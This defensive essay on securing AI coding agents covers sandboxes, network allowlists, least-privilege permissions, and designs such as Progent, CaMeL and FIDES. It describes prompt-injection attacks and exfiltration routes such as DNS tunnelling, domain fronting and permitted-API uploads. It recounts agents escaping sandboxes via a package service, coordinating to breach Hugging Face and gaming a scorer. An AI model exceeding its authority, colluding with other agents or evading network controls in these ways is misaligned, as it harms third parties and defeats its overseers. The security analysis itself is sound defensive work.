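Write protection does not help if the malicious configuration arrives with the repository. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copied a repository to review somebody's changes. At startup, Claude Code read the project's settings and ran a hook defined there before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading these settings until the user has agreed.

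The ban also does not cover the project's ordinary code, such as tests and build scripts, which the shop's agent has to be able to edit. A build server may later run that code with more permissions than the agent had. The sandbox does not restrict code that runs outside it, so the owner should review the agent's changes before any other machine runs them.

### Egress and the reach of an allowed destination

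Blocking network traffic by default prevents an attacker from taking remote control of the agent's machine and stops most direct theft of data. NVIDIA's team recommends a short allowlist, enforced for example by a proxy, a program that forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest. This will also block some harmless work, such as installing a package that fetches a file from an unlisted site, unless the owner adds that site to the list.

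The limit must include name lookups. Before a program contacts a site, it normally asks a DNS server for the site's numerical address, and the name it sends can carry data. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September 2026 after catching an agent using DNS to reach an outside chatbot. The NVIDIA team recommends permitting only trusted DNS servers. But a trusted server may forward a query to a server the attacker controls, so it is safer to have the proxy look up the listed names and to block all other lookups from the sandbox.

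Anthropic's deployment guide describes several limits of allowlists. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's lightweight sandbox checks only the site name that a program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic. A program may therefore be able to supply a permitted name while sending its encrypted request to another site behind the same provider, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts traffic can detect the mismatch, but programs will accept it only if the owner installs its certificate in the sandbox. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly, which fails if the sandbox has no other route to the network.

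Even if a proxy identifies every destination correctly, the agent can still use whatever a permitted service offers. Claude Cowork had to reach Anthropic's service, so its allowlist included api.anthropic.com. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to a permitted address.

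Anthropic's engineers allowlisted an address so that the agent could call the model, but the entry also let the agent upload files to any Anthropic account. They concluded that an allowlist entry is better thought of as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations. They now use a proxy that accepts requests to that address only if they carry the temporary key issued to the agent's VM.

The same problem could arise at the shop. If the package registry accepts uploads, a stranger could put an access key in a bug report and ask the agent to publish the server list as a package. A proxy that permits only downloads would block the upload, but the agent could still leak a little data through its choice of which packages to request. On the issue tracker, a rule about destinations cannot distinguish a useful comment from a stolen list, because both go to the same place. According to the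 industry group CoSAI, a sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource but not what it may do there.

### How long the sandbox lives

A sandbox that lasts for months accumulates code, secrets and whatever an attacker has left in it, so the NVIDIA team recommends managing its lifetime. In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, sandbox files last for one session. Starting each task in a new sandbox prevents a planted file from affecting the next task, but the agent has to download packages again and loses notes that might have saved it time. Deleting the sandbox also destroys evidence unless the owner exports the logs first.

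Anything that survives a run can carry an attack into later runs. Anthropic lists memory features, instruction files, shared workspaces and the stored state of scheduled agents among the places where a planted instruction could persist and reload at each start. Caches and package servers shared by sandboxes are easy to overlook because they belong to the infrastructure rather than to any one run.

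### Settings for the shop's agent

The owner could combine these choices as follows.

```
isolation      microVM with its own kernel, no display or spare devices
harness        outside the microVM; runs no code from the repository
account        ordinary user without administrator rights
limits         2 processors, 2 GB of memory, 100 processes
system files   read-only
/workspace     fresh copy of the repository, read and write, except
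                 read-only: data/servers.csv, CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md,
                            all agent settings and hooks, Git hooks
                 left out:  .env files, private keys, access tokens
/tmp           500 MB, kept in memory
network        none, except one channel to a proxy outside the microVM
proxy          package registry: download packages
               issue tracker:    read reports, post comments
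               everything else:  refuse, including other name lookups
lifetime       one run; export the trace and code changes, then delete
```

The limits on processors, memory and processes come from a sample container configuration in Anthropic's guide, and the owner may have to raise them for a large test suite. That sample makes the code read-only, which suits an agent that only analyses it, but this agent has to edit the code and run it. The host should enforce the network rule and the read-only restriction on files, because code that gains administrator rights inside the microVM could switch off any limit the microVM enforces on itself.

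Because the harness runs outside the microVM, the microVM does not need to contact the model's provider. The provider's address, through which files leaked from Cowork, is therefore not on the list of allowed addresses. The proxy also adds the issue tracker's key to requests, so the key never enters the sandbox.

These settings would stop an agent from sending the server list to an unknown machine, stealing a private key or planting a hook for the next run, but they would not stop the original attack through the bug report.

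The NVIDIA team proposes several tiers of rules to handle needs that the owner did not foresee. Some files stay off limits even if someone approves access, the agent can use the workspace mostly freely, the owner permits a few named exceptions in advance, and a person decides every other request case by case. One approval must not cover later requests, because the next connection to the same site may carry something different.

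### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped sandboxes that shared several features with this design. Each run had its own container and no direct connection to the internet. Agents installed software through an internal package service, which fetched packages from outside.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with several safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. The agents used flaws in the package service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that serve its datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took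 part.

The package service was the boundary that failed. On 9 July, one agent gained full control of the VM that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went through the package service instead. The agents could reach the service and the service could reach the internet, so once the agents found a way to misuse the service, they could reach the internet through it.

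The package service also connected agents that were supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, an AI-testing organisation, and one from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the service. About 700 of them joined the attack. Giving each agent its own sandbox did little to isolate them, because the service was not built to keep its users apart and agents could leave messages with only the permissions they needed to install packages.

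OpenAI noticed parts of this well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
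| 4–5 July | The package service crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI revoked credentials and rebuilt the service, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the service | OpenAI investigated, stopped the tests and connected them with Hugging Face the next day |

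The rebuild erased the message board and closed one known flaw, but by 8 July agents had got back on the internet through the new service and set up another board. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found signing keys and code that agents in earlier runs had left in the package service's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. The same day, other agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container belonging to the service. Supporting services therefore need isolation and updates as much as the sandboxes do.

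OpenAI then required every such research workload to run in a microVM, initially blocked all their outbound connections, and removed the package service from that environment. It is now building two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. It is also isolating or replacing any service that could let workloads bypass these controls, and preventing workloads from changing their own network limits. OpenAI also widened its monitoring, and claims that its current monitor of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is only weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different attack, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for exactly this kind of behaviour after the breach.

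Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was investigating itself. METR worked mostly on the period from 7 to 13 July and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 long transcripts, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. On the motive of the agents under investigation, OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

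The shop's agent is less likely to attack its sandbox, since nobody asks it to hack anything. In preliminary tests at OpenAI, running the model with the harness and instructions of the company's commercial coding agent could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure to less than one per cent of the original level. But the agents at OpenAI also misbehaved because they could not complete their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. A bug that the shop's agent cannot fix with the packages it may download could create similar pressure on a smaller scale. The owner should treat a report of failure from the agent as an acceptable result.

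### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

The incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Willison's summary of the July 2026 disclosure describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Claude had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a partner, and it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

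The network barrier was missing in these cases, so no agent had to get past it. The shop's owner can easily guard against this mistake by trying to reach an unlisted site from inside the sandbox before every run, and refusing to start the agent if the connection succeeds.

### Does sandboxing suffice?

Many security specialists blame these escapes on poorly built sandboxes. Willison quotes one of them, Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open model from 2025 with suitable tools could have done the same in most networks. Ptacek thinks the escape is surprising only to people who assume OpenAI's sandboxes were sound. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, Meta's former technical lead for AI security, argues that the industry knew this could happen and did not take basic measures to prevent it. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder contends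 that events would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox. Coder sells development environments, so it has a commercial interest in this view.

OpenAI's own account largely supports them. Many workloads shared one credential for the package service, and the company rebuilt the service and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. Green adds that the rebuilt system still had a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But some of the flaws the agents used were new, so installing updates promptly could not have removed them. A good design would have had to prevent an agent that took over the package service from also gaining access to the internet.

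Green raises a different problem, which better isolation would not solve. In a passage that Willison quotes, he points out that agents in separate sandboxed test runs left each other instructions in the shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. He argues that if personal agents did the same through email, chat or shared documents, this would create the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. Green acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a self-copying prompt injection outside research, though OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass one on.

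The messages at OpenAI influenced agents that had doubts. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. These agents were unusually persistent and had reduced safeguards, so ordinary agents may be harder to influence.

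*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem. This middle position fits the evidence better than either camp's. Ptacek and Saxe are right that OpenAI left an avoidable route to the internet, and the shop can avoid the same mistake by not letting its agent use any service that has wider access than the agent should have. Green's problem would remain, because the agent has to read what strangers write on the issue tracker, and other people's agents may read what it posts there.

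## Giving the agent only the authority its task needs

A sandbox limits what the shop's agent can reach, but the owner must separately restrict the agent's authority within those limits, such as its right to post on the issue tracker. Under the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975, every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes this principle along with their advice to refuse access by default and grant it only by explicit permission. It argues that coding agents routinely do the reverse, because they inherit the files, network access and credentials of whoever installs them.

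### Why the least set is hard to find

The checkout service needs only the three calls on the owner's list, but an agent's needs depend on its task and may change during a run. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to the code-hosting site GitHub. If the user logs it in with a broad access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools.

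Attackers can exploit authority that an agent has but doesn't need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token restricted to reading one repository would have prevented this. But the user may next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

Automated systems other than agents have excess authority too. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8 per cent of which had more permissions than they needed. Someone could work out the right permissions for a fixed workflow once and keep them, but the right permissions for an agent depend on its task. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. The shop's agent, for example, needs data/servers.csv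 to repair the status page but not to fix the rounding bug.

Even a single task may have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases in which either of two permissions would be enough and neither includes the other. For example, the shop's agent might diagnose a failing test by running it in the sandbox or by reading the build server's log. Microsoft's published privilege levels can give both permissions the same value, so a ranking does not always determine which one to grant.

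### Identities and credentials

The owner can start by giving the agent its own account, as industry guidance recommends. An agent that uses a developer's account has all of the developer's permissions, and nobody can tell from the issue tracker's log which of the two posted a comment. A separate account also lets the owner block the agent without blocking the developer. If several agents work on one task, each needs its own permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) notes that a single policy for the whole task cannot give two agents different authority.

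The next step is to make credentials expire sooner. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents avoid holding long-lived secrets and get a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. If a key expires after ten minutes, a thief who finds it in a log the next day cannot use it. But short-lived credentials do not stop an attack during the run, such as the one through the bug report, which takes only three steps.

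Withdrawing a permission early has a similar limit. *Lingering Authority* (2026) presents Portico, a monitor that grants a coding agent access to files and commands for one part of a task and revokes it when that part is done. But whatever the agent has already read stays in its context. If the shop's agent reads the server list and then loses access to the file, it can still copy the contents into a comment.

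The agent does not have to hold credentials. The shop's proxy already adds the issue tracker's key to requests outside the sandbox, but it does this for harmful comments as well as useful ones. The key should therefore grant only the rights the task needs, which here are reading reports and posting comments.

### Read-only tools and single operations

If one tool both reads and writes, the owner cannot let the agent read without also letting it write. With separate tools, the owner can withhold the tool for posting comments from a run that only sorts bug reports. Giving the agent both tools and trusting it to choose the weaker one is risky. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30 per cent of cases.

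*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes to correct this tendency through instructions and training. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) used training to reduce a small model's rate of excess-authority errors from 4.56 to 0.79 per cent. But only a check outside the model can reliably stop the remaining errors.

A permission can be narrower still and cover a single operation. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, describes a support agent that should change the delivery address on account 123 but changes it on account 132 because of a typo in a ticket. The customer database reports success because the agent's token lets it update any record. AAIF suggests issuing a permission that covers one address change on account 123 and expires after use. The mistaken update would then fail. However, this permission does not specify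 the new address, so an attacker could still plant text that makes the agent redirect the customer's parcels. Preventing that would require the permission to include the address the customer approved.

The shop could likewise let its agent post only one comment, on the report the developer named. This would stop the agent from flooding the issue tracker or replying to other reports, but the attack needs only one comment on that report.

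The owner can also limit what a tool returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists removing sensitive fields from the output as one of the levels of least privilege. The shop could give its agent a copy of the server list with every letter and digit replaced by an x. The blank row would still crash the status page, but the agent would have no sensitive data to leak. A masked copy would not reproduce a crash caused by a particular server name, so the owner may sometimes have to provide the real file.

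### A limit on refunds

Policies can restrict the arguments of a tool call as well as the choice of tool. Marc Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, gives an example for an agent that issues refunds. Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, and the policy is in Cedar, a language for access rules. In simplified form:

```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"process_refund",
  resource == Gateway::"refund-gateway"
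)
when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. In Cedar, "context" means the details of the request, not the text that the model sees. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every call against the policy and refuses any call that no rule permits. The agent cannot bypass the gateway because its sandbox blocks all other network traffic.

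Suppose planted text causes the model to request a refund of 5,000 for a customer. The gateway refuses because the amount exceeds the limit of 500. It would refuse this request however the attack was worded, because it checks only the caller's identity and the arguments of the call. This guarantee assumes that the refund tool pays out the amount the gateway checked, in the currency the owner intended.

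The policy does not limit the number of refunds, so an attacker could get the agent to issue a hundred refunds of 499, and every call would pass. The policy also allows a refund of 499 for an order that cost 20. Brooker mentions a stricter policy that limits each refund to the original price and allows one refund per order. This would prevent both abuses, but the gateway would have to look up the price and keep a record of earlier refunds. Even then, an attacker could have the agent refund every order in full.

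Such rules work well for refunds because an amount is a single number. On the issue tracker, the shop's owner could also require the report number to match the one in the developer's request. The shell is much harder to restrict this way because its argument can be a whole program.

### How Progent fits a policy to the task

The refund limit is the same for every task. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model instead writes a policy for each task and revises it during the run. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the current policy.

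A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, such as a comparison, membership of a list or a match with a text pattern. Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, the agent gets a message explaining the refusal and can try something else. A rule can also have Progent end the run or ask the user.

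In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which are to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

| What the agent has just done | Change to the policy | How Progent handles it |
|---|---|---|
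| Received the request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Starts with this policy |
| Read Alice's email | Also allow reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages | Asks for approval |
| Found that the user's Slack name is alice | Allow Slack messages only to alice | Applies it automatically |
| Read the planted instruction | None, or allow sending email if the instruction deceives the policy model | Asks for approval of any addition |

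To decide whether a change needs approval, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and otherwise an expansion. The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would refuse. It finds none when the policy changes from messaging anyone to messaging only alice. If a change removes ten permissions and adds one, it still counts as an expansion. The solver can settle the question because the rules are simple conditions, not arbitrary programs.

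The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An organisation can also write fixed rules that override the generated ones, for example to forbid a tool in every task.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks with attacks planted in the data. OpenAI's gpt-4o acted as the agent and wrote the policies. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agent remained about as good at its legitimate tasks.

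The researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so these results did not depend on careful approvals. Without any updates, the initial policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, but the agent would probably have needed more approvals if the researchers had not allowed harmless read-only tools in advance.

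The paper gives no figures for the delay Progent adds or the extra tokens (units of text) its models process. Progent makes one model call to write the initial policy. After each tool call, it makes another to decide whether the policy may need updating, and sometimes one more to write the update. A run with twenty tool calls would therefore need 21 to 41 extra model calls.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, retested Progent with newer Claude models. AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence, so a low rate of successful attacks would have been little evidence that a defence worked. They instead tested whether each defence would allow calls that the agent had not made. They generated 10,471 such tests from AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks and weighted the unnecessary calls by potential harm, from 1 for a needless read to 27 for an irreversible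 action affecting money or other people.

When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies, Progent would have allowed 10.3 per cent of the unnecessary calls by weight. An ideal list of the tools needed for each task, with no limits on their arguments, would have allowed 35.5 per cent. Progent's policy updates during the run removed authority the agent did not need. Freezing the initial policy raised Progent's figure to 16 per cent and hardly changed the share of necessary calls it allowed.

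In one task, a user asks the agent to adjust the rent payment after a notice from the landlord. Progent allowed the agent to change the rent to the correct amount, 1,200, but it would also have allowed 0 or 0.01.

Neither study tests a coding agent on coding tasks. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, which includes a coding agent, but they used AgentDojo's tasks. The proxy they used between the agent and its external tools cannot control built-in tools, which in a coding agent could include the shell.

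### When a model writes the policy

Progent's model writes the initial policy from the user's request, which Shi and colleagues assume is honest. At the shop, the developer may just ask the agent to fix the bug in a certain report, without naming the files it needs, because those details are in the stranger's report. The model has to guess which files to allow if it writes the policy before reading the report, but if it reads the report first, the stranger can influence what the policy allows. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, acknowledges the same weakness in a classifier that predicts permissions from a task's description. If an attacker poisons the description, the classifier will grant too many permissions.

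*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing policies by hand and because a model's updates to those policies rely on prompt engineering. It recommends that a separate model, isolated from the agent, evaluate the updates. This would help if the agent's context already contained planted text. But if the separate model has to read the same bug report to learn what the repair requires, the stranger can try to deceive it too.

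The solver is a stronger protection because planted text cannot make it classify an expansion as a narrowing. Someone still has to approve or reject each expansion, and people often approve requests without much thought. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of the permission requests from its coding agent.

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy model, such as planted instructions to allow every tool. They again approved all expansions automatically, and successful attacks increased only slightly. This is encouraging, but the result covers only certain models and three kinds of attack, and those models may respond differently to other attacks.

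Automatic narrowing can also go wrong. Suppose the policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack, and planted text gives the attacker's name as the user's. A deceived model could narrow the policy so that the agent can message only the attacker. The change adds no permission because the old policy already allowed messages to the attacker, so the solver would accept it. Monotonic confinement still holds, but it protects the user only as well as the last approved policy.

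The owner can reduce these risks by writing the outer limits by hand and letting a model choose only within them. Parkinson and colleagues call such limits an envelope. Under their proposal, any extra authority an agent received would use up part of a budget that refills over time, and the agent would lose that authority when its lease expired.

They would also forbid any session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The price of further authority would rise as a session approached this combination, by a factor of

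s = 1/(1 − φ)

where φ is the fraction of the three elements the session has already had. One element gives a factor of 1.5 and two give 3, while the system always refuses the third. Giving up access would not reset the count, because the agent might remember what it had read. Like the ban on sending messages after reading a file, this rule would stop the attack on the shop but also prevent the status-page repair. The proposal is a concept that Parkinson and colleagues have not yet evaluated.

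An owner can find out by experiment which tools a recurring task needs. *PRISM* (2026) removes tools one at a time or in combination and checks whether the agent can still complete the task. The result does not rely on a model's assessment of what the task needs, but a tool that was unnecessary in the experiment may be essential in an unusual case.

### Narrow permissions and failed tasks

Noyan measured how often permissions predicted from a task's description are wrong, using 600 tasks at an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. On 100 tasks held back for testing, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission from 11 per cent and granted an unnecessary one to 42 per cent. A much smaller model trained for the purpose withheld a necessary permission from 21 per cent and granted an unnecessary one to 23 per cent. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable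 system should withhold necessary permissions from fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and be right about at least 90 per cent of the permissions it granted. No setting of either model met both conditions.

The security benefit was still large. Limiting permissions by department removed 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted exposure that came from giving every agent all 15 permissions. Adding the small model's predictions raised the reduction to 84.4 per cent. This second figure also counts permissions that the model wrongly withheld, so part of the reduction came from blocking useful work.

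Sharma and colleagues measured failed tasks directly by running agents with and without each defence. In the results below, Claude Sonnet 5 made the defences' decisions.

| Defence | Unnecessary calls allowed, weighted by harm | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which judges each call from the user's request | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
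| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A, which writes one policy at the start | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, which judges each call | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A allowed nearly the same share of unnecessary calls, but agents completed 37 percentage points more tasks with Progent. Similarly tight permissions can therefore cause very different numbers of failed tasks. A single wrong refusal can make a task fail if the agent has no other way to complete it. The quality of the policy model also matters. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Progent reduced task completion by 5.2 points and AC4A reduced it by 46.4.

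Small differences in the table mean little. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the AC4A test with identical input, the share of unnecessary calls that AC4A allowed varied between 9.6 and 13.6 per cent. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27 per cent of the labels that marked calls as necessary or unnecessary, and the rest came from the researchers' rules.

The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty because it has one repository and few sensitive files. Its owner could write two permission profiles by hand, one without data/servers.csv and one with it, and have the developer choose before the agent reads the report. The default profile would leave the file out of the sandbox, so an attack hidden in a report about rounding could not steal it, whatever commands the agent ran. If a repair needed the file, the run would fail and the developer could start another with the wider profile. The status-page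 repair would still put the real list at risk from the stranger's instructions, because that task needs both the file and permission to post a comment.

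## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted text

Even with narrow permissions, the shop's agent still chooses among the allowed actions, and the stranger's report can influence that choice. Some designs fix the agent's steps before it reads anything a stranger wrote. The owner then again has a short list of permitted steps for one task, something like the checkout service's diagram, and ordinary software can enforce it.

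### Fixed menus and fixed plans

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can reliably meet this standard, so they describe six patterns for more limited agents.

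In the simplest pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions. For example, a customer-service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. The model translates the customer's question into one of these actions and never sees the result, so text planted in the result cannot affect it. However, programmers have to foresee every useful action.

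In a more flexible pattern, the model writes a plan before carrying it out. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, the model commits to reading the calendar and emailing her boss. An instruction planted in a calendar entry cannot add a step or another recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

Another pattern limits what a model that reads untrusted text can return. For example, to collect this month's invoices, the agent starts a separate model for each file. That model can only answer yes or no to whether the file is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as one.

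### How CaMeL works

In 2023 the developer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers only by name, as in a command to the harness to display "email summary 1".

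In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified a gap in this design and presented CaMeL, a system they built to close it. Willison retells their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested, and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has planted text in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document there even though it is following a correct plan.

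CaMeL therefore also keeps track of where each value came from:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
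4. The interpreter labels each variable with its sources and with who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks the labels against a policy.

For Bob's document, the policy might permit email only to trusted addresses. Because the address came from the notes, the interpreter would prompt the user before sending anything.

The designers chose Python because language models write it well. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that some of Python's features, such as error handling, make it hard to analyse in advance how information flows through a program. It proposes a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

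### The bug report in CaMeL

Suppose a developer asks the shop's agent to fix the bug in report 482 and explain the fix to whoever reported it. The privileged model has not seen the report, but it could write a program like this:

```
report = read_report(482)
path   = ask_quarantined("Which file has the bug?", report)
code   = read_file(path)
patch  = ask_quarantined("Write a patch", report, code)
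apply_patch(patch)
run_tests()
reply  = ask_quarantined("Explain the fix", report, code, patch)
post_comment(482, reply)
```

The owner labels most source files as public and data/servers.csv as staff-only. The interpreter would then label the variables as follows.

| Variable | Depends on | Who may read it in the rounding repair | Who may read it in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| report | The issue tracker | Anyone | Anyone |
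| path | report | Anyone | Anyone |
| code | The file at path | Anyone | Staff |
| patch | report, code | Anyone | Staff |
| reply | report, code, patch | Anyone | Staff |

The stranger's instruction can still mislead the quarantined model, which may name data/servers.csv as the faulty file and copy its contents into the reply. But the reply carries the server list's label, so the interpreter blocks it from being posted to the issue tracker, which anyone can read. The interpreter would also block a summary in the model's own words, which a check of the comment's text could easily miss. If the stranger asks the agent to publish the list as a package, nothing happens, because the program has no step that publishes packages.

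This policy also blocks less than the ban on sending anything after the agent has read the file. The interpreter allows the program to post a fixed sentence such as "This bug is fixed", even after the status-page repair, because the sentence does not depend on the server list. It would still block a harmless explanation that a blank row caused the crash.

### How FIDES plans during the run

CaMeL's privileged model writes the whole program at the start. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one step at a time and see some of the results. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data a confidentiality label, which determines who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it is trustworthy. In the more detailed version, each label is a set of people. For text that combines x and y,

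readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Cem are allowed to read x, and Ben, Cem and Dee are allowed to read y, then only Ben and Cem are allowed to read a combination of x and y. If Ann, Ben and Cem could have written x, and Ben, Cem and Dee could have written y, then any of the four could have influenced the combination.

The planning model's context has a label too. If a stranger's email entered the context, every later decision would count as untrusted, and the policy would forbid consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable whenever the email's label is more restrictive than the context's. The planning model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to later tool calls. A policy can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message body.

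If the planning model needs information about the hidden text before it can continue, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the query is whether any of three emails requests a meeting. The yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. The answer is still untrusted, but the owner can write a policy that accepts such small answers.

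For the shop, the planning model could give the quarantined model a list of 256 source files and have it pick the one the report concerns. The answer carries at most 8 bits (log₂ 256), and the planning model can then read that file and choose its next step. A stranger could still make the planning model read the wrong file, but could not tell it what to do there. The planning model should leave data/servers.csv off the list unless the repair needs it.

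FIDES tracks information that the agent copies from one place to another, but not information that leaks through its choice of actions. If the agent downloads one package when the server list has a blank row and another when it does not, an observer can learn whether the list has a blank row. Preventing this would require the agreement between runs that the scheduling assistant violated. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive because the agent could hardly do anything in public after reading a secret.

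### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, combines its 97 user tasks with 36 attacker goals across four simulated environments. A program checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o in 2025. The basic planner in their results is an ordinary agent loop that puts everything it reads into the context. The task figures come from runs without attacks.

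| Planner | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
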